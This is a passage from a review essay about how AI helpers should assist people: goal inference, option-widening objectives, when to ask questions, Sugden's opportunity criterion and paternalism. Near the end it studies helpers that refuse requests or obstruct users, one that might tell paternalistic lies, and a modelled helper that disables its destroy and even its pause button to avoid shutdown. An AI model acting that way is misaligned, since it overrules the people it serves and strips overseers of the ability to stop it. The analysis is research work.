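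REVOIR also asked less when users could correct a wrong answer. Suppose a person at the cupboard can hand back a wrong item and name the right one, and that this lowers the score by 0.1, the same as answering a question. Asking first scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.90. A blind guess scores 1 − 0.75 × 0.1, or about 0.93, on average, because a quarter of the time there is nothing to correct. Acting first therefore makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo, but much less so when the helper is deleting files.

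### The case against interrupting

How disruptive a question is depends on what it interrupts. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) reviews evidence that interruptions disrupt people less when they come between tasks. It also cites research suggesting that pupils who get help before they have struggled with a problem can lose the chance to learn from it, so even accurate help can come too soon.

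Language models can adjust their questions to how busy the user is, if someone tells them. In *LHAW* (2026), researchers told the model Sonnet 4.5 that its user was waiting beside it for questions, was working on something else but available, or was very busy and should be disturbed only to prevent a factual failure. The busier the user seemed, the more the model gained from each question.

One person may also have several assistants. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of two coding agents working for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The paper assigns separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time they spend answering, and for each period a task remains unfinished. An agent can search old records before or after it asks,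 and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the chance of success is 25% for the first search, 17% for the second and 10% for the third. Eventually the agent should stop looking and ask.

An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, even if it isn't especially uncertain, because it can keep working while the person answers. Wang and colleagues also proved that no method of ranking questions by a score calculated separately for each agent is always best, since answering one question delays the answers to all the others. Their method for coordinating pairs of tasks reduced costs by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

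In *Assistance Without Interruption*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) require a robot to help with household tasks without interrupting the person or needing their attention, so it can't ask questions. While somebody washes a tomato, it might bring a knife to the counter. They count how many steps this saves the person. But the robot receives the person's whole sequence of steps in advance, so the benchmark tests how well it chooses when to help with a plan it already knows. A robot that had to work out the plan would sometimes bring the wrong thing, and the person would then have to deal with it.

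### Keeping a record of goals

An assistant could avoid repeated questions by remembering what people say they want. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems used at work keep an explicit record of users' goals. The record would link a request like "summarise this report" to its larger purpose, such as preparing for a meeting, and would distinguish goals the user has endorsed from those the system has only inferred.

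They argue for combining the two because people often leave out objectives they later recognise as important, and a system can suggest these from other evidence but can't detect all of a person's priorities. They also cite a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on equally relevant, better formulated goals from an AI system.

At the cupboard, a note that makes tea 70% likely is as useful as one observed step toward it. But an old note can do harm. Suppose it makes tea 97% likely and each other item 1%, but the person now wants coffee. After they take one step toward the coffee, the helper still considers tea 92% likely and fetches it. It would fetch coffee only after three steps toward it. Molinaro and colleagues therefore propose that the record change continuously and that users be able to contest it. Whether such a record improves help has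 not yet been tested, and they list privacy and monitoring among the problems to solve.

### What each method needs to know

None of these methods works without information about the person.

| Method | What the helper needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | A list of possible goals with probabilities, a model of how people pursue each one, and the person's actions | It becomes confident in a wrong goal |
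| Discrete or entropic choice | Which states the person can reach; for entropic choice, also how often they reach them | It counts differences the person doesn't care about |
| Du and colleagues' proxy | Which moves are open to the person | It keeps the person away from goals that end their options |
| Effective empowerment | The person's actions and the states that follow | It increases influence over things that don't matter |
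| Empower | Finished examples of human work and a model that predicts text | It completes what most people would write |
| Individual power | A list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one | It overestimates what the person can do |
| Asking | A person who knows the answer, and the cost of interrupting them | It gets a wrong answer or wastes their time |
| Recorded goals | What the person has said they want, and whether it still holds | It serves a goal they have dropped |

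Discrete choice needs the least information about the person, but also has the least protection against offering them options that nobody wants.

### Weighting goals by a changing belief

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course in the conclusion of their paper. The helper would start out ignorant of the person's goal and update a belief as it watched them, but would go on maximising their power. In place of the plain sum over goals, it would use an average weighted by that belief:

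I_b(s) = log₂ Σ_g b(g) C(s, g)^ζ.

With equal weights, this differs from individual power only by a constant, so the helper behaves as before. If all the weight is on one goal, the helper tries only to make that goal attainable.

At the cupboard, with ζ = 2 and no discounting, fetching A scores log₂ b(A) and unlocking scores log₂ 0.95², or about log₂ 0.90. The helper therefore fetches A only when b(A) is above about 0.90. It unlocks after one step, when b(A) is 0.70, and fetches A after two, when b(A) is 0.94. The threshold is higher than 0.75 because this version leaves out the effort of getting up.

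Heitzig and Potham propose adjusting how fast the helper learns and unlearns. If the helper gives each step half its usual weight as evidence (by taking the square root of the likelihoods), b(A) is 0.70 after two steps, 0.86 after three and 0.94 after four, so it fetches after four steps instead of two. If it gives the steps no weight, it always unlocks. To unlearn, it could move a fifth of its belief back to an even spread before each decision. Then b(A) could never exceed 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, and the helper would keep unlocking however often the person went for A.

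The mixture would reduce one problem with a list of equally weighted goals. If the helper watched somebody ignore a panel of lamps for a week, it would give less weight to goals that involve the lamps and stop installing more. The mixture wouldn't help a person whose goal is missing from the list. The designer also has to choose the rates, which determine how soon the helper stops offering people a choice and starts acting on its guess. Heitzig and Potham haven't tested the idea.

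Robots that share control with a person already use a simpler way of weighting goals by belief. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), the robot calculates a movement for each possible goal, averages the movements weighted by the goals' probabilities, and blends the result with the person's command. The robot's share of the blend depends on how confident it is. The average can be a bad movement even when each movement in it is good. For example, if two cups stand on either side of a vase and seem equally likely to be the goal, the average movement heads for the vase. Averaging the value of each action across the goals, as in the formula above, avoids this problem.

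In Du and colleagues' grid, inference was faster but sometimes left the person stuck beside a block that covered the goal. They suggested a different combination, in which the helper would infer the goal as usual but switch to maximising empowerment when the person stopped moving, which would make it push the block away. The helper would need some way to tell whether the person was stuck or had reached the goal.

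## Preference satisfaction or opportunity as the standard of help

The cupboard comparison gave a helper 1 for the right item and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers who trained helpers to widen options also scored them by landings, apples and cooked meals. These scores all measure whether somebody got what they wanted, and most welfare economists judge policies the same way. Fumagalli explains that, on this standard, a preference is satisfied when the thing somebody prefers comes about, whether or not it gives them pleasure. An open cupboard is then worth having only if it gets people the right item more often or with less trouble than a guess would.

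The economist Robert Sugden thinks the options themselves should be the standard of help. He came to this view after two decades of research on how people's choices depart from the economic theory of rationality.

### Sugden's argument

Sugden proposed the standard in *The opportunity criterion* (2004) and used it against new arguments for paternalism in *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism* (2008). He developed it in a 2018 book, which he summarised a year later in *The community of advantage* (2019). The argument has four steps:

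1. People often choose inconsistently.
2. No neutral method picks out the true preferences behind inconsistent choices.
3. People still have an interest in being able to get whatever they might come to want.
4. Economists should therefore judge policies by the opportunities they give people.

Many economists accept that people choose inconsistently but treat the inconsistency as error, which Sugden does not. If customers take whichever snack catches their eye, the psychology of attention explains their consistent and inconsistent choices equally well, and psychologists don't need to distinguish correct choices from mistaken ones to explain them.

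The second step rests partly on the objection that nobody has found a rational agent inside the person, and partly on the difficulty of defining error. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, the best-known advocates of correcting people's mistakes, judge people's decisions by their informed preferences, meaning those they would have with complete information. Sugden and his colleague Ben McQuillin replied that ideas such as complete information are "inescapably normative", because somebody has to decide which facts a person ought to have in mind, and that decision includes a view about what is good for them.

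For the third step, Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* gives the example of a 30-year-old choosing a pension. The 30-year-old can see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing whether, at 70, they will want a world cruise, a house deposit for their children or a bequest to stray dogs. A financial adviser can agree without judging what matters in the client's life.

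The example is persuasive partly because it is about money, which is useful for nearly any goal. Anyone with £300 a week can buy everything that someone with £200 a week can. Helpers often have to choose between options that are less flexible than money.

Sugden argues for the Individual Opportunity Criterion, which holds that more opportunity for a person is better than less, from that person's own point of view. Opportunity over time includes the chance to change one's mind. Sugden addresses the criterion to citizens deciding what they would want a government to do for them, not to a planner deciding what would be good for them. He writes that anyone who wants to stop somebody from making a bad choice should try to persuade the person making it.

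The criterion is harder to extend to a whole economy, because what one person can buy depends on what others will sell. Suppose one person has a tin of tea, another has a tin of coffee, and a rule forbids them to trade. They might both want to swap, so the rule deprives them of an opportunity, whatever they actually prefer. Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, proved that competitive markets leave no group of people without an opportunity of this kind, without assuming that people's preferences are consistent. The criterion has no bearing on whether the initial distribution of tea and coffee was fair.

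### Menus that don't contain one another

Sugden ranks one menu above another only when it contains everything in the other and something more. A cupboard with tea, coffee, juice and cocoa therefore ranks above a cupboard with only tea. But the criterion does not rank tea alone against coffee and juice.

The opportunity criterion may not even settle whether to unlock the cupboard. Fetching the tea lets the person have tea without getting up, while unlocking the door gives them a choice of four drinks but makes them get up for any of them. If the effort matters to the person, these are different options, and neither menu contains the other. The criterion clearly favours unlocking only if the helper is still willing to fetch the tea.

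Economists have tried to rank the remaining menus. Pattanaik and Xu proposed three axioms in 1990, which Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, apply to interactions between several people. The axioms concern how much freedom of choice a menu offers:

- **Indifference between no-choice situations.** All menus with a single item offer the same freedom.
- **Strict monotonicity.** A menu of two different items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
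- **Independence.** Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, they leave no alternative to counting. Suppose one door leads to tea and coffee, and another to engine oil, brake fluid and antifreeze.

1. Tea alone and oil alone offer equal freedom, because neither leaves a choice.
2. Add coffee to both. By independence, {tea, coffee} equals {oil, coffee}.
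3. Coffee alone equals brake fluid alone. Add oil to both, and {oil, coffee} equals {oil, brake fluid}.
4. So {tea, coffee} equals {oil, brake fluid}.
5. By strict monotonicity, {brake fluid, antifreeze} beats {brake fluid}. Add oil to both, and {oil, brake fluid, antifreeze} beats {oil, brake fluid}.

The second door therefore offers more freedom than the first. Similar steps work for any two finite menus, so the one with more items always offers more freedom. Discrete choice applies the same measure to states by counting how many another agent can reach. A designer who finds the result absurd has to reject at least one axiom.

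Pattanaik and Xu themselves pointed out a problem with independence. Someone who can travel only by train and someone who can travel only in a blue car both have no choice. If both are also offered a red car, the first can choose between a train and a car, while the second can choose only the car's colour. Independence still requires the two menus to count as offering equal choice.

Basteck and Lojkine propose counting two options as one if nobody would ever care which they got. This solves the problem of the cars only if no possible traveller cares about colour. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, give a similar example, in which one person knows ten walking routes to work and another can either walk or cycle. The second person has fewer options but more variety. Counting also fails when there are infinitely many options, as when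 someone can stop anywhere along a road.

### What makes an option worth having

Amartya Sen rejects the axiom that all menus with only one option offer equal freedom. Being made to walk home and being made to hop home on one leg both leave no choice, but he thinks it odd to call them equally free when anyone would rather walk. For Sen, options contribute to freedom according to what people have reason to value. He thinks unchosen options matter too, because the option to eat distinguishes someone who is fasting from someone who is starving, even when both eat equally little.

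In his 1999 book *A Measure of Freedom*, the political philosopher Ian Carter argues that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning value beyond that of the particular things a person is free to do. One reason is that people who can't foresee which options will matter have reason to want more freedom, even though they can't say which options they want it for. Carter can accept that the door to the three car fluids offers more freedom and still deny that it offers the more valuable options.

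A goal-agnostic helper relies on something like Carter's reason, since it doesn't know which options will matter to the person. But this reason gets weaker the more the helper knows about what people want, and everyone knows at least that people are more likely to choose tea than brake fluid as a drink.

In 1982, Peter Jones and Sugden suggested using that kind of general knowledge to measure a menu by how well it caters for the preferences that would be normal or reasonable in the person's position. A thirsty person might want tea or coffee, but none of the three fluids. This gives sensible answers, but somebody must decide which preferences are reasonable, and Sugden later conceded that any such judgement is contestable. The list of human goals that Heitzig and Potham hope to draw from language models would raise the same question.

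Fayard and colleagues seek a compromise between valuing a menu only by its best item and valuing the availability of all its good ones. They discard every option that another beats on all dimensions, such as going to work on one leg when walking is possible. They then assign a value to each remaining option and pass it through a function that expresses how much the person cares about having a choice. Depending on its shape, the function gives most of the weight to the best options or gives more to the rest. The method needs a value for every option, which they acknowledge is a strong requirement. According to Sugden, people with inconsistent preferences can't supply such values.

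### Fumagalli's case for preferences

Fumagalli argues that these difficulties count against making opportunity the standard. Governments regularly have to compare menus of options when neither menu contains the other. Attempts to fix the method of counting options tend to reintroduce preferences, because whether two options really differ depends on what people care about. Sugden responds by accepting that opportunity can't be measured directly. That may be tolerable for someone making a general case for markets, but a helper that can provide only one of two menus has to choose between them.

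Fumagalli also doubts that options have value in themselves. People who know their preferences are unstable don't always value the chance to act on them. An option that satisfies none of a person's preferences doesn't seem to improve their life, and some options make it worse by being addictive or making a decision harder.

Giving people more options can leave them all worse off. Suppose two people share a task that is worth 3 to each if they both do their part, and then both gain the option of shirking. If only one shirks, the shirker gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both shirk, they get 1 each. Each does better by shirking, whatever the other does, so two self-interested people both shirk and get 1 instead of 3. This is weaker evidence against the claim that more options are better for an individual, because each person loses from the other's new option, not their own.

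One might reply that options are valuable because people might come to want them. Fumagalli answers that their value would then come from preferences, and that somebody would have to decide which possible preferences count. The philosopher Martin van Hees replies instead that even a worthless option can matter because it gives the person responsibility. For example, someone who returns a lost wallet deserves credit only if they could have kept it. This shows that some unwanted options have value, but the argument is hard to extend to a panel of lamps.

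Fumagalli gives a qualified defence of preferences, since reconstructing informed preferences requires assumptions about what is good for people. He argues that measuring and valuing opportunities requires such assumptions too, so switching the standard to opportunity doesn't avoid them.

### Ranking options without a hidden preference

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees with much of Sugden's criticism but not with his conclusion that economists should stop ranking individual options. She begins with a dilemma about what a person's "true" preferences are. If they are real mental states, it is implausible that everyone who chooses inconsistently has a consistent set of them. If they are what the person would want under ideal conditions, they may not reflect what the person cares about now. For example, someone who already knew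 everything might not want to read, but that is no reason to think that a curious person doesn't want books.

Thoma's solution is to start from desires about the features of options. A customer in a cafeteria wants food that is tasty, healthy and cheap, and forms a preference between snacks only when they have to choose. One snack might be tasty and healthy but expensive, another tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third healthy and cheap but bland. The customer's desires may be too vague to determine which is best, in which case the customer can reasonably take whichever is at eye level.

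This interpretation supports Bernheim and Rangel's method, which first tests for clear mistakes. The method then counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the customer never takes the liquorice, wherever it is on the counter, the method counts every other snack as better for them. If they take chocolate on some days and a banana on others, depending on where they are placed, the method ranks neither above the other.

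Thoma notes that Sugden's ranking is incomplete too. But the gaps are in different places. Bernheim and Rangel's method can rank bringing chocolate above bringing liquorice, while Sugden's criterion can't compare the two because neither one-item menu contains the other. Sugden thinks it is better to offer chocolate and a banana than chocolate alone, even to someone who would take the chocolate anyway, but Bernheim and Rangel's method gives no reason to add the banana.

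Sugden replied that desires may depend on context as much as choices do. People give more importance to whatever they are thinking about, so the customer's concern for health may change with what is on the counter. If so, desires are no more stable a starting point than preferences.

Sugden also questions how economists identify mistakes. In an experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, people valued the same investment twice, once after learning its final payout and once after learning its rate of return. For example, $1,000 might be described as growing to $1,967 in ten years or as earning 7% a year for ten years. If someone who doesn't understand compound interest gives two different values, the researchers treat the one based on the payout as correct. Sugden objects that a payout and a rate of return are like two languages for describing the same investment, and neither is more correct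 than the other.

Sugden's objection is strongest if the researchers know only that somebody failed a test on compound interest. If the person says they expect 7% a year to turn $1,000 into $1,700, they hold a false belief they would presumably want to correct. A helper can tell them the right figure without deciding how much they should value it. Sugden accepts that correcting a mistake may be unobjectionable in simple cases, such as when someone misremembers which fruit is in a box.

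### Binding one's future self

Suppose that one morning somebody asks a helper to lock up the biscuits and keep the key until the next day. At ten that night, they ask for the key. A helper that judges its help by how much opportunity the person has at each moment would hand it over.

Sugden describes a responsible agent as someone who regards all their actions, past, present and future, as their own. Such a person treats their future preferences as theirs even if they don't yet know what those preferences will be, or would now like them to be different. They don't want to restrict themselves, so in his formal work Sugden gives zero value to a present opportunity to restrict later opportunities.

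Schubert (2015), in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, objects that this person is not a convincing role model. People who are uncertain about their future preferences can reasonably want to constrain them. Sugden's approach requires everyone's agreement, and a standard that dismisses that wish won't win it. Schubert would ask instead whether institutions let people try out and learn new preferences.

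Fumagalli adds that it is unclear why the self who acts should have priority over the self who plans, when the planner's choices often serve the person better. He quotes Schubert and Malte Dold, who describe Sugden's responsible agent as "a faceless being that stumbles through life".

Schubert also takes the responsible agent to endorse future preferences unconditionally. Sugden, in a reply also titled *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, calls this reading misleading. Future preferences may come from careful thought or from years of becoming the kind of person one wants to be, as well as from passing whims. Accepting them in advance only means leaving later decisions to oneself. A responsible agent can still resolve not to eat biscuits and keep to it, but doesn't want anyone else to enforce the resolution.

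He also doubts that people mainly want to learn new preferences. Most shoppers would rather have a supermarket that sells what they usually buy than a niche shop full of things they have never tried. Smokers who want help quitting are probably more concerned about lung disease than about acquiring new tastes.

Sugden concedes that some people want others to constrain them, for example against addictive products, and that his criterion may need to be amended for such cases. People can't rely on markets to meet this want, because markets tend to supply both the constraints and the means of escaping them. Sugden considers these cases exceptional, but Fumagalli thinks people often constrain themselves.

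Sugden defends his view partly on the grounds that he is writing about public policy. A law has to apply to millions of people, most of whom never asked for a constraint. A personal helper can keep the key for the one person who asked without locking up anyone else's biscuits, so the rarity of such requests is a weaker excuse for ignoring them. The helper still has to decide what to do at ten o'clock, when having more options isn't obviously what the person wanted help with.

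### When larger menus and higher welfare coincide

Basteck and Lojkine show that under certain conditions nobody has to choose between the two standards. They study mechanisms, which are rules that ask people to report their preferences and then select an outcome. A person's menu is the set of outcomes they could bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's stays the same. At the cupboard, a helper that asks what the person wants and fetches it offers a menu of four items, while one that asks but always brings tea offers a menu of one.

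The result requires the mechanism to be strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can ever do better by misreporting their preferences. It also requires that tastes can vary widely enough that any outcome could be a person's single favorite. Under these conditions, one mechanism is at least as good for a person as another, whatever anyone's preferences turn out to be, if and only if it always gives that person a menu that includes every option they would have had under the other.

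A strategy-proof mechanism always gives people the best item on their menu, so adding items to the menu can't make anyone worse off. Conversely, suppose one helper offers tea, coffee and juice, and another offers only cocoa. Someone whose favourite is cocoa would do better with the second helper. To be at least as good for every possible person, the first helper would have to offer cocoa too.

Likewise, for a whole population, one mechanism improves on another without making anyone worse off if and only if nobody's menu shrinks and somebody's grows.

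The equivalence fails if some outcome could never be anyone's favourite. Suppose the drinks are tea, coffee and dishwater, and everybody ranks dishwater last. A helper that brings whichever of tea and coffee the person prefers is better for everyone than one that always brings dishwater. But the first helper's menu doesn't contain dishwater, so by the test of containment it doesn't offer more freedom than the second.

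The theorem also doesn't imply that a satisfied person has much freedom. Basteck and Lojkine mention a benevolent master's slave, who may have high welfare and no power. Someone who loves tea does just as well with the helper that always brings tea. The two standards agree only when a helper has to be good for everyone it might serve, including people who want something other than tea.

Counting options has a similar justification under a stronger assumption. If every strict ranking of the items is equally likely, a larger menu gives a person a better chance of getting something they rank highly. With four possible items, the chance that a person's favourite is on the menu rises from 25% if the menu has one item to 75% if it has three. The assumption fails when the items include tea and antifreeze, because people are much more likely to want tea.

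The theorem's first condition, that people get the best item on their menu, fails when people make mistakes. The person at the open cupboard takes the wrong item 5% of the time. If they want tea, they are certain to get it from a menu of tea alone, but they get it only 95% of the time from the full cupboard. The larger menu therefore leaves them worse off, even though it contains the smaller one.

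Contradictory preferences are a more basic problem, because the theorem assumes that everyone can rank all the outcomes consistently. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea has no consistent ranking. If a helper adds juice to a menu of tea and coffee, we can't use preference satisfaction to judge whether this person is better off, because whichever drink they choose, they would prefer one of the others. Sugden would call the larger menu an improvement, but a theorem that assumes consistent rankings can't show whether he is right.

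## Paternalism in both approaches

Suppose someone asks for biscuits. One helper keeps the cupboard locked because it has inferred that the person would rather be healthy. Another keeps it locked because eating the biscuits now would leave the person fewer options tomorrow. Both overrule the person. The first helper is paternalistic in a familiar way, but it is less clear whether the second is paternalistic or just bad at helping.

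### Three conditions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests that X acts paternalistically toward Y by doing something, or by failing to do it, if:

1. This interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X does it without Y's consent.
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

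A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient distress meets all three conditions. Someone who takes a drunk friend's car keys only to protect other drivers doesn't meet the third.

The first condition is the hardest to apply. Dworkin gives the example of a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. It isn't obvious that she limits his liberty, since the pills are hers. A helper that declines to fetch biscuits raises the same question. If the cupboard is open, the person can still take some, so the helper has only withheld a service. But if the helper has the only key, its refusal keeps the person from the biscuits.

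The second condition is met when a helper ignores a refusal, and also when the person doesn't know what the helper is doing. A program that quietly rearranges someone's calendar acts without their consent, even if they never objected.

*Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition, which includes interfering with how somebody makes a decision and acting with indifference to their values, preferences or desires. A helper designed to ignore what a person wants could meet the indifference part of this definition, but to count as paternalistic it would also have to act for the person's own good.

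### Soft and hard, means and ends

Dworkin explains the difference between soft and hard paternalism with an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to die, the soft paternalist would let him. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway.

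Another distinction is between means and ends. If somebody is about to jump out of a window because they believe they will float to the ground, they are mistaken about the means, and stopping them serves their own ends. If they want to jump because they think spontaneity is important, stopping them replaces their end with someone else's. Dworkin calls people who would interfere only with means weak paternalists, and those who would also interfere with ends strong paternalists.

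### Is some steering unavoidable?

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, argue that anyone who sets up other people's choices cannot avoid influencing those choices. In their example, a cafeteria director can arrange the food for the customers' good, at random, or to make the customers as fat as possible. They doubt that anyone would recommend the last two.

Their main evidence comes from American pension plans. At one company, enrolment among new employees rose from 49% to 86% when the employer began to enrol people automatically and let them opt out. Either rule affects what people do, so the employer would still influence them by keeping the old one. Making everybody choose isn't neutral either, because many employees would rather not have to choose. In a longer article, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) add that people's preferences are often unclear and ill-formed, so defaults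 and wording inevitably influence what they choose.

Dworkin replies that Thaler and Sunstein have changed the meaning of "paternalism". They call a policy paternalistic if it aims to influence people's choices in a way that makes them better off, so their definition doesn't require interference. Dworkin thinks they could replace "paternalism" with "benevolence" and lose nothing important. A helper has to present options in some order, but it can do so without blocking any of them.

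This reply shows that influence can be unavoidable without paternalism being unavoidable, but it doesn't show that all steering is harmless. Dworkin discusses a more useful test, which is whether the person would reject the influence if they knew about it, and whether it would then stop working. In one experiment, office workers paid for their coffee more often when a picture of eyes hung above the pot, and most hadn't noticed the picture or connected it with paying. In a study of end-of-life care, by contrast, a default worked just as well after researchers told people about it. An assistant can apply the test by explaining why it has put one suggestion first.

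Thaler and Sunstein also propose choosing the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. A low opt-out rate is weak evidence that people like an arrangement, since Thaler and Sunstein think inertia may be the main reason defaults work.

### Overruling a request for the sake of a truer wish

A helper that infers goals treats a request as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose that after watching somebody for a month, it assigns a probability of 0.9 that they want to give up biscuits and 0.1 that they simply want biscuits. It assumes that they would ask for biscuits with probability 0.95 if they simply wanted them, and with probability 0.5 if they wanted to give them up, because of cravings.

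When the person asks for a biscuit, the probability that they want to give up biscuits falls to (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 0.83. If wrongly refusing is as bad as wrongly agreeing, the helper refuses. If it treats each further request as new evidence, the probability falls to 0.71, 0.57 and 0.41, so it hands over the biscuits at the fourth request.

If the helper instead assumed that cravings make people ask with the same probability, 0.95, no number of requests would change its conclusion. A designer can therefore make a helper unresponsive to what people say without instructing it to ignore them.

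The helper's action would still be paternalism even if it gave the person what they really want, because Dworkin's third condition includes acting to promote someone's values.

Correcting a mistake about means is easier to justify. If the biscuits contain nuts and the person is allergic, the helper can say so and then do as the person asks. A soft paternalist would approve of a short delay while the helper checked that the person had understood.

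The distinction between means and ends is not always clear, because most ends are also means to something else. Somebody may want a biscuit for comfort, and comfort so that they can get back to work. A helper that infers this could offer them a walk instead and describe it as a better means to their own end. The further it traces somebody's reasons, the more of their choices it can treat as mistakes about means.

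### Inferring motives from a screen

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from screenshots of their computers. Language models record what somebody did, propose motives that would explain a day's behaviour, and then look for motives that connect behaviour across several days. If a student has ChatGPT do her homework although she wants to learn the subject, an assistant using these inferences might set aside time for her to study.

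Nine people rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated the inferred motives as more revealing of who they were than an earlier system's statements (1.17 against −0.37). They also rated the motives as slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Twelve other people compared actions that an assistant proposed for their tasks. Actions based on inferred motives met their underlying needs better than actions based only on the task (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7), and the two were equally useful in the short term.

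The system also made a more worrying kind of error when it correctly identified that one participant's evenings of cooking with friends competed with his research, but inferred that this was bad for him. He disagreed, though only after wondering, "do I have a problem?" Another participant said that the system had observed her only during spring break and described her as she was that week.

Zhao and colleagues name paternalism as a risk of their approach, but they think an assistant with no view of what would be better for a person will only reinforce what that person already does. They suggest giving people more say, for example by letting them edit the assistant's proposals. The assistant in the study advised people by proposing actions for them to consider. If it had declined the cooking invitations on the researcher's behalf, it would have met all three of Dworkin's conditions. People's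 ratings show that they often recognised themselves in the descriptions, but don't show whether they would accept being overruled because of them.

### Goals that require giving up options

Helpers that widen options can overrule people in a different way, by preserving options those people want to give up. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper kept another agent out of the dead end where that agent's apple was, and Du and colleagues' copilot hovered when the player wanted to land. Many ordinary goals also involve giving up options, as when someone enters a one-way tunnel, makes a vow, spends their savings or lets somebody else decide.

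Suppose someone has saved enough to buy any one of 16 things, including a ring, and would then have no money left. Before the purchase, they have log₂ 16 = 4 bits of individual power. Afterwards they have the ring and log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A helper would do no better by never letting them buy anything, because they could then get none of the 16 things, but it might make them wait.

With ζ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.9 per day, each day of waiting subtracts about 0.30 bits, because everything the person could buy comes a day later. A helper that added up their power over time would impose a wait of 13 days, since the thirteenth day still adds 0.05 bits and a fourteenth would subtract 0.26. Heitzig and Potham combine power over time with a more complicated formula, but they also expect their helper to delay irreversible orders, partly because the person keeps the power to decide for longer. A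 soft paternalist would let somebody buy the ring once they clearly understood what they were doing, whereas a helper that adds up power over time scores highest when people can spend their savings but don't.

A vow is harder to accommodate because its purpose is to remove options. A promise to stay with somebody means little if leaving is just as easy afterwards. Some commitments close some options but open others. For example, a bank will lend money for a house only to somebody who is bound to repay it, and a helper that looked far enough ahead could take that into account. But a monk who takes a vow of silence neither gains options this way nor seeks them.

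An option-widening helper handles delegated decisions badly, even when little is at stake. If somebody says, "You pick," the helper still gives them more options and makes them choose. Thaler and Sunstein's point about pensions applies here too, since the person may have wanted not to have to choose.

### When obstruction is only an error

The copilot that hovered interfered with the player without consent. But Dworkin's definition of paternalism also requires a belief that the interference is good for the person, and the copilot had no such belief, only a bonus for keeping the craft's options open. By that definition, its interference was an error rather than paternalism.

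The designer may believe that protecting people's options is better for them, even if the helper has no such belief. If the designer builds the helper for this reason, knowing that it will sometimes stop people from doing what they want, the designer acts paternalistically through the helper. If the designer didn't foresee that the helper would stop people, they have only made a mistake.

The player is equally stuck whether the helper overrules them by mistake or by design. A better measure or a longer look-ahead may correct a mistake, but if the designer intended the helper to overrule people, a better measure will only make it do so more precisely.

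Heitzig and Potham's helper is closer to paternalism, because they argue for increasing people's power partly on ethical grounds. They expect the helper to give people the means to harm themselves only if it thinks they most probably won't do so. They also warn that it might give people false beliefs about how others will behave when the truth would make everybody less able to reach their goals. That would be a paternalistic lie, which Dworkin considers wrong unless there are strong enough reasons for it. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the helper when people's beliefs about each other's behaviour differ from what it expects.

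### Pausing the helper and destroying it

A person may also want to get rid of the helper. Heitzig and Potham modelled this with two buttons, one that pauses the helper and one that destroys it. The helper can enable or disable either button. Each working button gives the person one more bit of power, because it gives them one more thing to decide. In the rest of their life, they have y bits of power while the helper is active and only x without it. At each step, the helper expects them to pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q.

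For most values of these numbers, the helper leaves the pause button on and switches the destroy button off. In one simulation, y is 100, x is 90 and the helper's discount factor is 0.99. The pause button adds 1 bit at every step, while a pause removes 10 bits for as long as it lasts. Leaving the button on is therefore worthwhile if the helper expects to be paused less than about a tenth of the time, and the limit in the simulation is roughly 1 in 11.

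The destroy button also adds 1 bit at every step, but pressing it removes the 10 bits for good. If p is 5%, an approximation in Heitzig and Potham's proof implies that the helper leaves this button on only if q is below about 0.1%, meaning that the helper is nearly certain the person won't destroy it.

A more useful helper is harder to stop. If p is still 5%, the same approximation implies that the helper would disable even the pause button once its assistance was worth more than about 20 bits.

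The helper in this model stops people from destroying it because they would be less able to reach their other goals without it, not because it values its own survival. If it does this for the sake of their interests, it meets Dworkin's third condition as well as the other two. Mill set a respectable precedent for restricting people's freedom now to protect their freedom later when he argued that they shouldn't be able to sell themselves into slavery. But people who destroy their assistant aren't enslaved. They still have 90 bits in the example, and the helper stops them because it has decided for them that this isn't enough.

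Heitzig and Potham suggest that it might help if the designer made the helper assume that, at every step, it has a small chance of becoming corrupt and starting to reduce people's power. The helper would then have a reason to leave the destroy button on, because a working button would protect people from a corrupt helper. Heitzig and Potham haven't calculated how large the chance would have to be.

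### People who hand decisions to an assistant

An assistant can end up deciding for somebody even when it doesn't refuse their requests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where people let an assistant take over their judgement, using 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

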